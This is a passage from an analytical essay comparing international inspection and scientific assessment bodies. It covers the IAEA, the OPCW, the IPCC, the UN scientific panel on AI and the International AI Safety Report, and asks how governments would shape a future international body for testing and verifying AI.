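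Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that an organisation can overcome this hesitation if it can keep secrets. They compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. When the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The fall is hard to attribute to secrecy alone, because many governments also accepted stricter inspections after 1997. Carnegie and Carson also warn that the arrangement gives governments that supply intelligence subtle influence.

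That influence can work without anyone lying. Suppose two rival countries each have four secret sites, and inspectors would find one in each without help. A member with good satellites tells the inspectors about the other three sites in the country it dislikes, but not about those in the country it favours. The inspectors check every tip honestly and report four violations in one country and one in the other. Each finding is correct, but the comparison is badly misleading. More honest inspectors would not solve the problem, although tips from the disliked country's allies might.

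Something similar may have happened in Iran. Israel stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018 and shared material from it with the IAEA, which helped direct inspectors to undeclared sites. But the inspectors found the uranium traces in samples they took themselves. They had also checked a member's intelligence in the case of the Niger documents, and rejected it.

The OPCW's report on Kafr Zeita drew on information from governments as well as interviews, samples, satellite pictures and computer models, according to Alwakeel News' *تقرير صادم عما ارتكبه الأسد في حماة عام 2016*. This mix makes it harder for one government to mislead the investigators. But other members may be unable to check the intelligence, because governments are encouraged to share it by secrecy that also hides where it came from. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that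 sharing intelligence is risky for both inspectors and intelligence agencies, but considers it critical to effective verification.

Secrecy can also shield an organisation's staff from oversight by its members. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, argues that IAEA specialists redesigned the safeguards system over about a decade without explaining the changes to member governments. Some members may have approved, but others could hardly supervise changes they did not know about.

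Governments can also be selective about which violations they publicise. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations can weaken a rule, because other countries learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. Governments that enforce the rules therefore have a reason to keep some violations quiet. If they do, a lack of public accusations against a country is poor evidence that it has complied.

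### Findings and consequences

Fact-finding has been more independent than enforcement in these disputes. The IAEA contradicted the United States over Iraq, and the OPCW blamed Syria, an ally of Russia, after a majority of member states had authorised it to name attackers. Enforcement depended on governments' interests and votes. The United States invaded Iraq despite the inspectors' findings, the Security Council did little about Syria, and the IAEA's Board took more than a year to report Iran to the Council.

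This difference makes sense because a false finding can embarrass the staff when new evidence appears, as it did in Iraq and Syria, whereas a government that votes against sanctions can say it prefers diplomacy. Alter's trustee argument fits the inspectors' findings quite well, since the usefulness of those findings depends on the inspectors' reputation for accuracy, but it does not fit the boards, whose members openly represent governments.

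The inspectors' independence is limited, however. Governments decided whether the OPCW could name attackers, removed its director, and supplied some of the evidence. Iran shows that a country under inspection can leave honest inspectors with almost nothing to report. An inspectorate could therefore reach its conclusions independently and still fail to answer the question its members care about most.

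These four disputes are also a poor sample. They are well known because governments quarrelled in public, and a director who quietly softened a report would have left no dispute to study. Two of them involved the same American administration within a year. Later checks were possible in Iraq and Syria only because their governments fell. The IAEA draws conclusions about more than 180 countries every year, and most attract no attention. A better test would use the IAEA's internal files to compare how long staff took to report similar discrepancies in friends and rivals of the United States.

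## How much do governments shape international scientific assessments, including those of AI?

Weapons inspectors can defend a finding by pointing to a sample or a forged document. Scientists who write an assessment mostly weigh other people's studies, so a government can change the message without disputing any facts, for instance by insisting that they drop a chart. Governments have a formal chance to do this at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), because they approve its summaries sentence by sentence. The two main international assessments of AI don't give governments a formal chance to do this.

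### How the climate panel produces a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists review published studies and write separate reports on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. A full set takes six to seven years, and each report goes through the same steps:

1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments agree on it.
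2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom governments have elected, chooses among them. For the current set, the bureaus chose 664 people from 3,771 nominations.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
4. The authors write a second draft and a summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both, and review editors check that the authors have considered every comment.
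5. The authors revise the text again, and governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary.
6. Government delegates meet, usually for a week or more, and go through the summary line by line with authors in the room.
7. The delegates accept the full report without discussing its chapters line by line.

In its rules, the IPCC calls the sixth step "approval" and the seventh "acceptance". By accepting the chapters, governments agree only that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. The authors remain responsible for the chapters' content. After acceptance, they may change the chapters only to make them consistent with the approved summary.

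Even that small exception has caused disputes. In 1995 delegates in Madrid argued over how strongly the summary should link warming to human activity, and settled on a "discernible" human influence. Ben Santer, who led the relevant chapter, then revised it, and critics accused him of removing doubts for political reasons. The IPCC replied that he had followed its procedures.

IPCC delegates decide by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence. When delegates cannot agree, they usually rewrite the sentence or drop it, although the rules also allow the IPCC to record differing views. Under consensus, even rare objections can affect most sentences. If each of 100 delegations independently had a 1 per cent chance of finding a given sentence unacceptable, only about 37 per cent of sentences would get through without an objection. Most objections lead to new wording rather than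 deletion.

The authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, so a government can remove a true statement much more easily than it can add a false one.

### What changes between the draft and the summary

In a 2016 paper in *Science Advances*, Katharine Mach and three colleagues compared successive drafts of IPCC summaries and found that the summaries generally grew, by 17 to 53 per cent in recent assessments. Delegates and authors had therefore added more than they removed, which is evidence against the view that governments simply cut whatever they dislike. But some of Mach's team had helped to run the process, and length is a crude measure because a summary can grow and still lose its most important chart.

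In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on limiting emissions. The authors' draft grouped countries by income, and its charts showed emissions rising fastest in the group that included China. The 1992 climate treaty expects more of developed countries than of developing ones, and charts based on current income could have helped rich countries argue that this division was out of date. Several developing countries objected, and the charts and much of the text on country groups were cut from the summary but stayed in the longer report.

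David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, who had worked on the report, described the dispute in *Science*. In the same issue, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on it, argued that choices about how to present data have political implications. China emits more than the United States in total but less per person, and the United States has emitted more since 1850. All three comparisons are accurate, but they suggest different answers to who should act first. The governments that objected were protecting their interests, but they also had a fair point about the categories.

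The cuts to the section on international cooperation are harder to defend. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped to lead the chapter behind it, wrote in an open letter after the meeting that governments would approve the section only without any text that made one of them uncomfortable, which meant deleting almost 75 per cent of it. He said that nearly all the delegates he dealt with, from rich and poor countries alike, behaved this way. This is one participant's account of one section, and the negotiators had an unusually direct interest in that section because it assessed the kind of agreements they were negotiating.

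Governments also press authors before the final meeting. In 2021 journalists obtained thousands of review comments on the next mitigation report. Saudi Arabia had asked the authors to remove a reference to urgent action, and Brazil and Argentina had objected to passages about eating less meat. A leaked early draft of the summary had recommended diets with more plant-based protein. The approved version refers to "balanced, sustainable healthy diets" and mentions plant-based foods in a footnote. Brazil and Argentina wanted this kind of change, but the authors also revised the draft for other reasons, so comparing the two versions cannot show what caused it. To find out, a researcher would need the authors' written replies to each comment and a record of the final session.

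### The chair and the timetable

Governments can also try to influence an assessment by choosing who runs it. Robert Watson, a British-born atmospheric chemist, had chaired the IPCC since 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In February 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have him replaced. The Bush administration later declined to renominate Watson and supported Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. In April 2002 governments elected Pachauri by 76 votes to 49.

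In this vote, as in the dismissal of José Bustani from the OPCW that same month, the United States got the result it wanted with the help of other countries. Many developing countries had a separate reason to vote for Pachauri, since the IPCC had never had a chair from a developing country. The IPCC's conclusions became firmer under Pachauri, even if the oil company had hoped for milder ones. In 2001 the panel had judged it "likely" that human activity caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it raised this to "very likely". The chair does not write the chapters or control their wording, so replacing one person had little chance of changing the findings.

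The main dispute over the current set of reports has been about when they should appear, which governments failed to agree on at several meetings in 2024 and 2025. The European Union and many small island states wanted them in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. India, Saudi Arabia and others objected that a faster schedule would leave developing countries too little time to contribute. The objection is reasonable, as poorer countries have fewer scientists to read long drafts. But a report that appears after the review cannot inform it, so a government that fears the findings can gain from delay without questioning any of them.

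American officials missed the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou in February 2025, and in January 2026 Donald Trump ordered his government to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. By withdrawing, the United States gave up its power to block sentences. Scientists from American universities could still help to write the reports, because observer organisations, like governments, can nominate authors, and American universities had already formed an alliance to do so.

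### Does approval bind governments?

Defenders of line-by-line approval usually argue that it makes governments share responsibility for the findings. A negotiator whose government has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in climate talks a year later. On this view, a summary that 195 governments have agreed to is worth the loss of some charts.

Government approval of scientific assessments has a mixed record of committing governments to the findings. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on warming of 1.5°C, but the United States said that acceptance did not imply its endorsement of the findings. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to let the conference "welcome" the report, although all four had taken part in a process that was supposed to commit them to it. Yet in 2021 the climate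 conference in Glasgow recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a 45 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, a figure that came from the same report.

Approval seems to make the findings harder to dispute on scientific grounds, since the four governments in Poland argued mostly about the choice of a verb. It did not make them act on the findings or thank the authors. The size of the benefit is unknown because nobody can say how the talks would have gone with an unapproved summary, but anyone can read what was cut in 2014.

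### The UN panel on AI

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and no government asked for a vote. Under the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add shorter briefs. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, about which governments are especially secretive.

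The Secretary-General holds an open call, gives "due consideration" to governments' nominees and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appoints. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it does not exclude people who work for governments or AI companies.

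The resolution also includes no step at which governments approve the panel's reports. The two co-chairs discuss the panel's work with the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, but the resolution gives governments no right to change a report. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, recalls that during the negotiations developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say over nominations, while rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, so he knows the negotiations well but was not neutral.

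Both sides agreed to limit technology companies' involvement, but according to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

In February 2026 the United States asked for a vote on the proposed members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved them, including two Americans, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, and Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, a Particle.news digest. Under a consensus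 rule, the American objection could have stopped the appointments.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the members had "full discretion" over its content. As UN experts on mission, they have also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The report warns that safeguards lag behind AI's abilities. It also states that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, figures that neither government would have chosen to open a debate on AI.

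An assessment can leave out findings even when governments have no say in it. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. Forty experts who must broadly agree can also leave out a sharp but disputed result, as delegates in Berlin did for different reasons.

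Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the report smooths over disagreements its mandate required it to document. They find it unclear how the panel chose its priorities, and note that its emphasis on the most advanced systems and catastrophic risk resembles the research interests of some prominent members. They also find it unclear whether governments filter the panel's reports. The resolution and the members' statement show that governments have no formal right to edit the reports, but neither document can rule out private influence.

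The panel's funding is a more obvious weakness. The resolution gives it no budget. The UN provides staff from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may contribute voluntarily, provided the contributions are public. The preliminary report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, as donors. Tucker and colleagues note that the report gives no amounts or conditions. They stress that the omission is not evidence of capture, but they would like donors to pay into a common pool so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work. Without a pool, the donors could become multiple principals, as they have at other UN bodies.

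Oweke reports that governments did not want to hand the work of supporting the panel to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN bodies compete for AI mandates and money. They preferred to draw on the whole UN system. According to the preliminary report, that office coordinates the secretariat, with help from staff of several other UN bodies. If Oweke is right about what governments wanted, this looks like mild slippage by UN officials. But the resolution left the arrangement to the Secretary-General, and the result arguably satisfies its wording. The people who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance, which limited the office's influence over the text.

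The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. At the end of 2026 the panel had therefore completed only one assessment, written in about three months. Governments may decide whether to continue the panel at a review during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, a few months after its first full report. Panel members who want it to continue will have that review in mind as they write. If governments influence the report, it may be because members anticipate their reactions, which would leave no record of an edit.

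### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the other main assessment, a report on the abilities and risks of advanced AI, after hosting a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Bengio later became Ressa's co-chair on the UN panel.

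Each country that attended the summit nominates a representative to an advisory panel, as do the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), these nominees can comment on drafts at two or more meetings. The chair tries to reach consensus with them but has the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Nominees who still disagree with a near-final version can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they cannot change the text themselves.

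Britain wrote the 2024 rules for the first report and expected to revise them for later ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second full edition, published in February 2026, states that the independent experts "collectively had full discretion" over its content. This spreads authority more widely than the 2024 rules did, but governments still have no vote.

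Twenty-nine countries nominated representatives for the 2026 edition, and its backers included Britain, China and the European Union. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one. The experts published it anyway. A government that dislikes the report can withhold its backing, which reduces the report's standing in that country somewhat but does not change its text. The loss of standing is larger than usual in this case because American companies build many of the systems the report assesses.

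Britain has more influence than the other governments. It chose the chair and pays for the secretariat, which collates the nominees' comments and coordinates the edits. In principal-agent terms, Britain is the report's main principal, although it has agreed with the other countries to provide the secretariat only until they find a permanent home for it. Britain could exert the most influence by appointing a different chair. Replacing Watson had little effect on the IPCC's findings, but this report's chair decides the wording, so replacing the chair would be much more tempting.

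The arrangement also gives one scientist an unusual role, since Bengio has led both the UN panel and the safety report. The two reach similar conclusions about AI agents and weak safeguards, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had different leaders and did not draw on much of the same research. This is not a criticism of his judgement. When governments lose the power to edit an assessment, it matters more who keeps that power and how they are chosen.

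### The Oxford proposal

Four months before the UN created its panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested giving governments a limited role in it. They wrote *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, in response to an early UN draft. Under their plan, a committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would write an annual report. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states, normally including leading AI countries, to sit alongside the committee for three-year terms.

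The council would approve the experts from a UN shortlist and would also approve the annual report. Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote. Changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. The council would aim for consensus on the whole report but could adopt it by the same majority. The proposal's case for the council resembles the defence of the IPCC, which is that governments are more likely to publicise and use a report they have helped to approve.

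| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | Oxford proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors? | A bureau that governments elect | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair | The council of states, from a UN list |
| Who settles the wording? | Governments by consensus for the summary, authors for the chapters | The panel's members | The chair, under the 2024 rules | The experts, unless two-thirds of the council overrule them |
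| What can one unhappy government do? | Hold up a sentence of the summary | Express its views in the General Assembly | Ask for its nominee's dissent to appear | Add a footnote |

The voting rule would protect the experts from isolated objections. If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so any 14 states could block it. At the IPCC, by contrast, a single government can delay a chart's approval. The footnotes would also let a government record its disagreement without removing anything from the text.

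However, the council would have more power in two respects than governments have at the IPCC. It could amend the whole annual report, while IPCC delegates edit only the summary. It could also overrule the experts and insert a claim they think is wrong, whereas IPCC authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Two-thirds of the council might well back such a claim if, for example, most members wanted the report to play down the risks of systems they hoped to import.

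The 14 states that could defend a sentence could also withhold approval in the vote on the whole report. They might use that threat to make the experts soften a finding that they could never have amended by vote. With a new report due every year, the experts would have little time to refuse and see whether the states carried out the threat.

Morse and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which approves the agency's safety standards. The comparison works for standards, which governments will have to apply, but less well for findings, since the Board does not rewrite its inspectors' measurements. If the council could edit the evidence, there would be less reason to treat the experts as trustees.

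The proposal is a little surprising from Lall, who found that organisations with more actual autonomy got better ratings. It is compatible with that finding if a scientific panel needs governments' attention more than a food agency does. The World Food Programme can feed people whether or not ministers read its reports, but an assessment that ministers ignore has failed at its main task. Lall's data do not show whether a council would get that attention.

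Under the proposal, expert working groups would publish their reports twice a year as preliminary drafts, before the council voted on the annual report that drew on them. Readers could then compare the experts' wording with the council's and see what governments had changed.

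## Whose agent would an international AI testing or verification body be?

Scientists who assess AI for governments work mostly from published studies, which nobody can stop them from reading. A body that tests AI systems, or checks whether countries keep to an agreement about them, needs access to the systems or to the computers that run them. As of December 2026, no worldwide body has a right to either. Governments have created a network of national testing institutes and a dialogue between the United States and China, but everything else is a proposal.

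### A network of national institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The network's mission statement describes a forum whose members cooperate "in line with our mandates" and share test results "as appropriate". It sets up no common secretariat and gives no member authority to instruct another.

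In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They met in Seoul in 2026 and finished their first guidance document, which advises outside testers on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs. The summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions no new powers for the network.

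The network is therefore nobody's agent, though each of its members is an agent of its own government. That government's control can be direct, as the American institute shows. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the job of assessing "adversary" AI systems as well as American ones, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. The network dropped "safety" from its own name six months later. American pressure may be the reason, but the timing is weak evidence for it because Britain's institute had already replaced "safety" with "security".

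The network has come closest to acting as one body in its joint tests. It has published three: a pilot in November 2024, a test of several languages and of cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in each test. The institutes that led a test also ran the AI models and built the tools for analysing the results. The United States did not take part in the third test.

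*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models attempted tasks in English and eight other languages, two other models judged whether they had behaved safely, and people checked the judgements. Kenya wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The judging models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, had no institute in the network.

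Money does not fully explain this division of labour, since Canada, like Kenya, has no documented role in running models in any of the three tests. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether either country had wanted a larger role.

The tests also provide little evidence about independence under pressure, since their purpose was to improve testing methods. Seah and colleagues identify the models in Singapore's part only by letters, so no company or government had much reason to object to the results. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) suggests linking the institutes' work to the UN's scientific panel. That could give the panel better evidence, but the institutes would still answer to their own governments.

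### The American-Chinese dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", but the two official texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are otherwise almost identical.

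In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly. Exchanging practices would involve much less cooperation than testing each other's models.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has delegated anything. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. The United States may be on its way to meeting the first condition, since Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. Even so, each government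 would decide what to tell the other about its own companies. A government whose leading developer had caused an embarrassing accident would have good reason to wait until it was sure of the facts before telling the other.

### What governments would hand over

The newest proposal would give an international body fairly modest powers. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a body that would set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The body would depend heavily on governments and companies to report incidents to the registry, even when reporting was against their own interests.

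*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would judge whether the country met minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could also make these bans a condition of certification. Governments usually have to act together to punish a rule-breaker, but this arrangement would make punishment the default unless they agreed to withhold it.

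The threat of losing certification would work well against a small country that needs access to large markets. It would be less credible against the United States, because members that banned American AI products would have to do without them. The verification body's staff would know this before they began an assessment, and might look harder for reasons to certify a large supplier than a small one.

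Lall and Carnegie, who co-wrote the proposal, have studied how governments misuse organisations, and the proposal warns that members might use this one for political ends outside its mandate or to get hold of leading developers' technology. Leaving contact with companies to national regulators reduces the second risk, but the organisation would then normally learn about a company from the government most likely to protect it. The scheme also requires governments to agree on minimum standards. In September 2026 Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

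The strongest central body appears in a draft treaty that aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its International Superintelligence Agency would have the same three main organs as the OPCW. The secretariat would track AI chips and their use, monitor chip factories, and police restrictions on research. A council of governments would have to approve any challenge inspection.

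If delay would endanger security, the agency's director could also immediately change some rules, including the limits on how much computation developers may use and the boundary of restricted research. A change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Staff tightening an outdated limit on their own initiative would normally count as slack, but here members would have granted them that discretion on purpose. The draft reserves council seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and so assumes that the United States and China would join an agency whose main job would be to restrain them.

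### Four features of AI

If governments created an international AI testing or verification body, its staff might follow orders, anticipate what powerful members want, or act on their own judgement. Four features of AI could make any of these more likely.

| Feature | Direct control | Anticipation | Staff autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states hold most of the capability | Washington and Beijing instruct the staff, separately or by agreement | Staff avoid findings that would drive either state out | Staff judge both by the same standard, and the rivalry stops either from taking over |
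| Companies hold the information | Home governments decide what companies hand over | Testers soften findings to keep their access | Staff can demand access and check it against other sources |
| Few people can judge the evidence | Governments with their own experts correct the staff's work | Staff reach conclusions that the leading institutes will endorse | Most members cannot challenge the staff |
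| Systems change within months | Staff need the members' approval for every update | Staff propose only the updates that leading states will accept | Staff reinterpret old rules because the council is too slow |

Several predictions could be true at once. For instance, the body might be independent of most members on technical questions and still withhold a finding about one of the two leading states.

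### Two rival powers

By the UN panel's figures, the United States and China together account for 90 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers. Much of the evidence about powerful members, however, concerns the United States alone. The World Bank sets fewer loan conditions for America's friends, which fits staff anticipating American wishes (or sharing American beliefs) better than it fits direct American control. Rivalry between the two countries might give an AI body's staff more freedom, as Copelovitch found that the IMF's staff had more when its largest shareholders disagreed.

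But those shareholders were disagreeing about loans to other countries. An AI inspectorate would have to inspect the two members whose departure would damage it most, and its staff might respond by trying to appear balanced. Suppose they find twelve breaches in one country and three in the other. A director who fears that the first country will leave publishes three true findings about each and keeps the other nine secret, without any government ordering it.

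Weapons inspectorates have shown some independence from powerful members, since the IAEA contradicted the United States over Iraq. However, the countries that inspectors accused, such as Syria and Iran, were much weaker than either AI power. The WTO's Appellate Body is a closer precedent because it ruled against the United States itself, which later disabled it. This is only one case, but it suggests that an AI verification body's staff may well be willing to report violations by a leading state, and that the greater danger is that the state would then disable the body.

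### Companies with the information

The American institute's access to models has depended on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release, but the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Britain's institute, the best-funded of its kind, also depends on companies to give it their models before release.

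In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard reported that the administration wanted to make sure the models were secure before companies shared them with partners. The administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed the change but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

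The American government cannot appoint the British institute's head or cut its budget, so it is not the institute's principal. It could still affect what the institute was able to examine, much as Iran could keep the IAEA out of its enrichment plants. The episode supports the prediction that home governments will control access, but it is not evidence that the institute softened any finding. The dispute ended within weeks, but Britain is a close ally with a strong institute and a minister who could lobby Washington. An international body that included China might find it much harder to regain access.

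Testers can also hold back without any such order. Adan and colleagues cite work by Meredith Whittaker, who argues that researchers who depend on companies' equipment feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access. Suppose a tester expects to examine ten more of a company's models, values each chance at 1, and thinks that a harsh report carries a 20 per cent risk of losing them all. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10, or 2, so a tester who weighs only these consequences will publish the report only if doing so is worth more than 2. The tester has this incentive even if the company makes no threats and does not intend to cut off access.

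A legal right of access would reduce this risk, though a company might still explain its model badly or supply documents late. AI developers could also lobby through their governments, as Malik and Stone think the World Bank's large contractors do. The developers would have extra influence because the body's staff could not do their work without them.

### Few people who can judge the evidence

Lall linked technical complexity to greater autonomy for staff. Hardly any diplomat could check a test of an advanced AI system, but this would protect the autonomy of an AI body's staff only if they had the expertise and equipment to do the testing themselves. The World Food Programme employed its own logistics experts. According to Adan and colleagues, the computing power, model access and other resources needed to test AI belong largely to the companies under test or to institutions in a few rich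 countries. The complexity of testing may therefore protect those companies and institutions rather than the international staff.

A study of twelve African projects by Adan and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when testers design their own tests but don't control the resources needed to run them. Adan and colleagues define independence as the ability to choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue. Some teams designed their own tests but relied on computing or model access that others supplied and could withdraw, and none of these teams achieved more than partial independence. Only two projects, Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa, scored high on independence, and both controlled the resources they used.

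This is suggestive, but Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so their definition partly builds in the link between independence and control over equipment, as they acknowledge. The projects were also much smaller than an international inspectorate. SAfriSenti used university hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding, which would support little testing of the most advanced systems. None of the twelve projects documented access to a company's model before release.

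In Malis and colleagues' model of the World Bank, by contrast, expert staff weaken a dominant member when other governments trust the staff's estimates. The model assumes that staff cannot misstate what they know. Governments without AI experts could not easily tell whether to trust an estimate, and many would probably ask an ally's institute. The staff would then need that institute's approval to convince the rest of the membership.

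Technical complexity could therefore make an AI body independent of 150 governments but dependent on three or four. A survey that averaged over all its members would rate the body as highly autonomous. A better test would be to find cases in which the international staff and a leading state's institute had reached different results on the same model, and check whose result appeared in the final report. In Lall's data, bodies that monitored compliance also tended to have less autonomy than the others, which is not especially encouraging for this kind of work.

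An AI body could avoid much of this dependence if it employed its own researchers and owned enough computing power to repeat a test. It would still need a right of access to the model.

### Rules that date within months

The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but took fifteen months to report it to the Security Council. Enriched uranium is just as dangerous a year later, but an AI council that took as long might rule on a model that its developer had already replaced. Existing cooperation on testing has not kept pace with AI development either. The network carried out its three joint tests within nine months, but Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published test after July 2025.

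Slow councils tend to leave more decisions to their staff. The IAEA specialists whom Hibbs describes took about a decade to redesign safeguards. AI inspectors might have to make equally large changes in a year, and members who learned of them late would find them hard to reverse. Barnett and Finnemore's account of refugee officials also shows how a series of reasonable exceptions can become a policy without anyone having chosen it.

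Rapid change could equally strengthen the members. An inspectorate with lasting rules can keep applying them during a quarrel in its council, whereas one that needs new authority every few months gives its members regular chances to refuse. The draft treaty's 30-day rule shows both effects. A director could lower a limit on computation overnight, which is a form of autonomy. But if the council was known to oppose the change, developers would only have to wait a month, and the director might decide the change was not worth a quarrel. A researcher who counted rejected changes would then find none and might wrongly conclude that the council and the director agreed.

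The evidence here is thinner than for the other three features, because no inspectorate has had to cover a technology that moves this fast.

### Checking without a go-between

If an international secretariat would be exposed to pressure, governments might prefer to check one another directly. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, sending their own inspectors to each other's sites. Satellites and spies also let a government look without permission. They can reveal a new data centre or its power supply, but they can't reliably show what its computers are doing.

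Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in 2025, describe how equipment could fill this gap. Their method relies on a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. The string does not reveal the data, but it later lets others confirm that the data have not changed. The check would work like this:

1. A data centre in the country under inspection produces commitments for its work as it goes along, and the other country receives them.
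2. The first country later sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
3. Equipment there confirms that the data match the earlier commitments.
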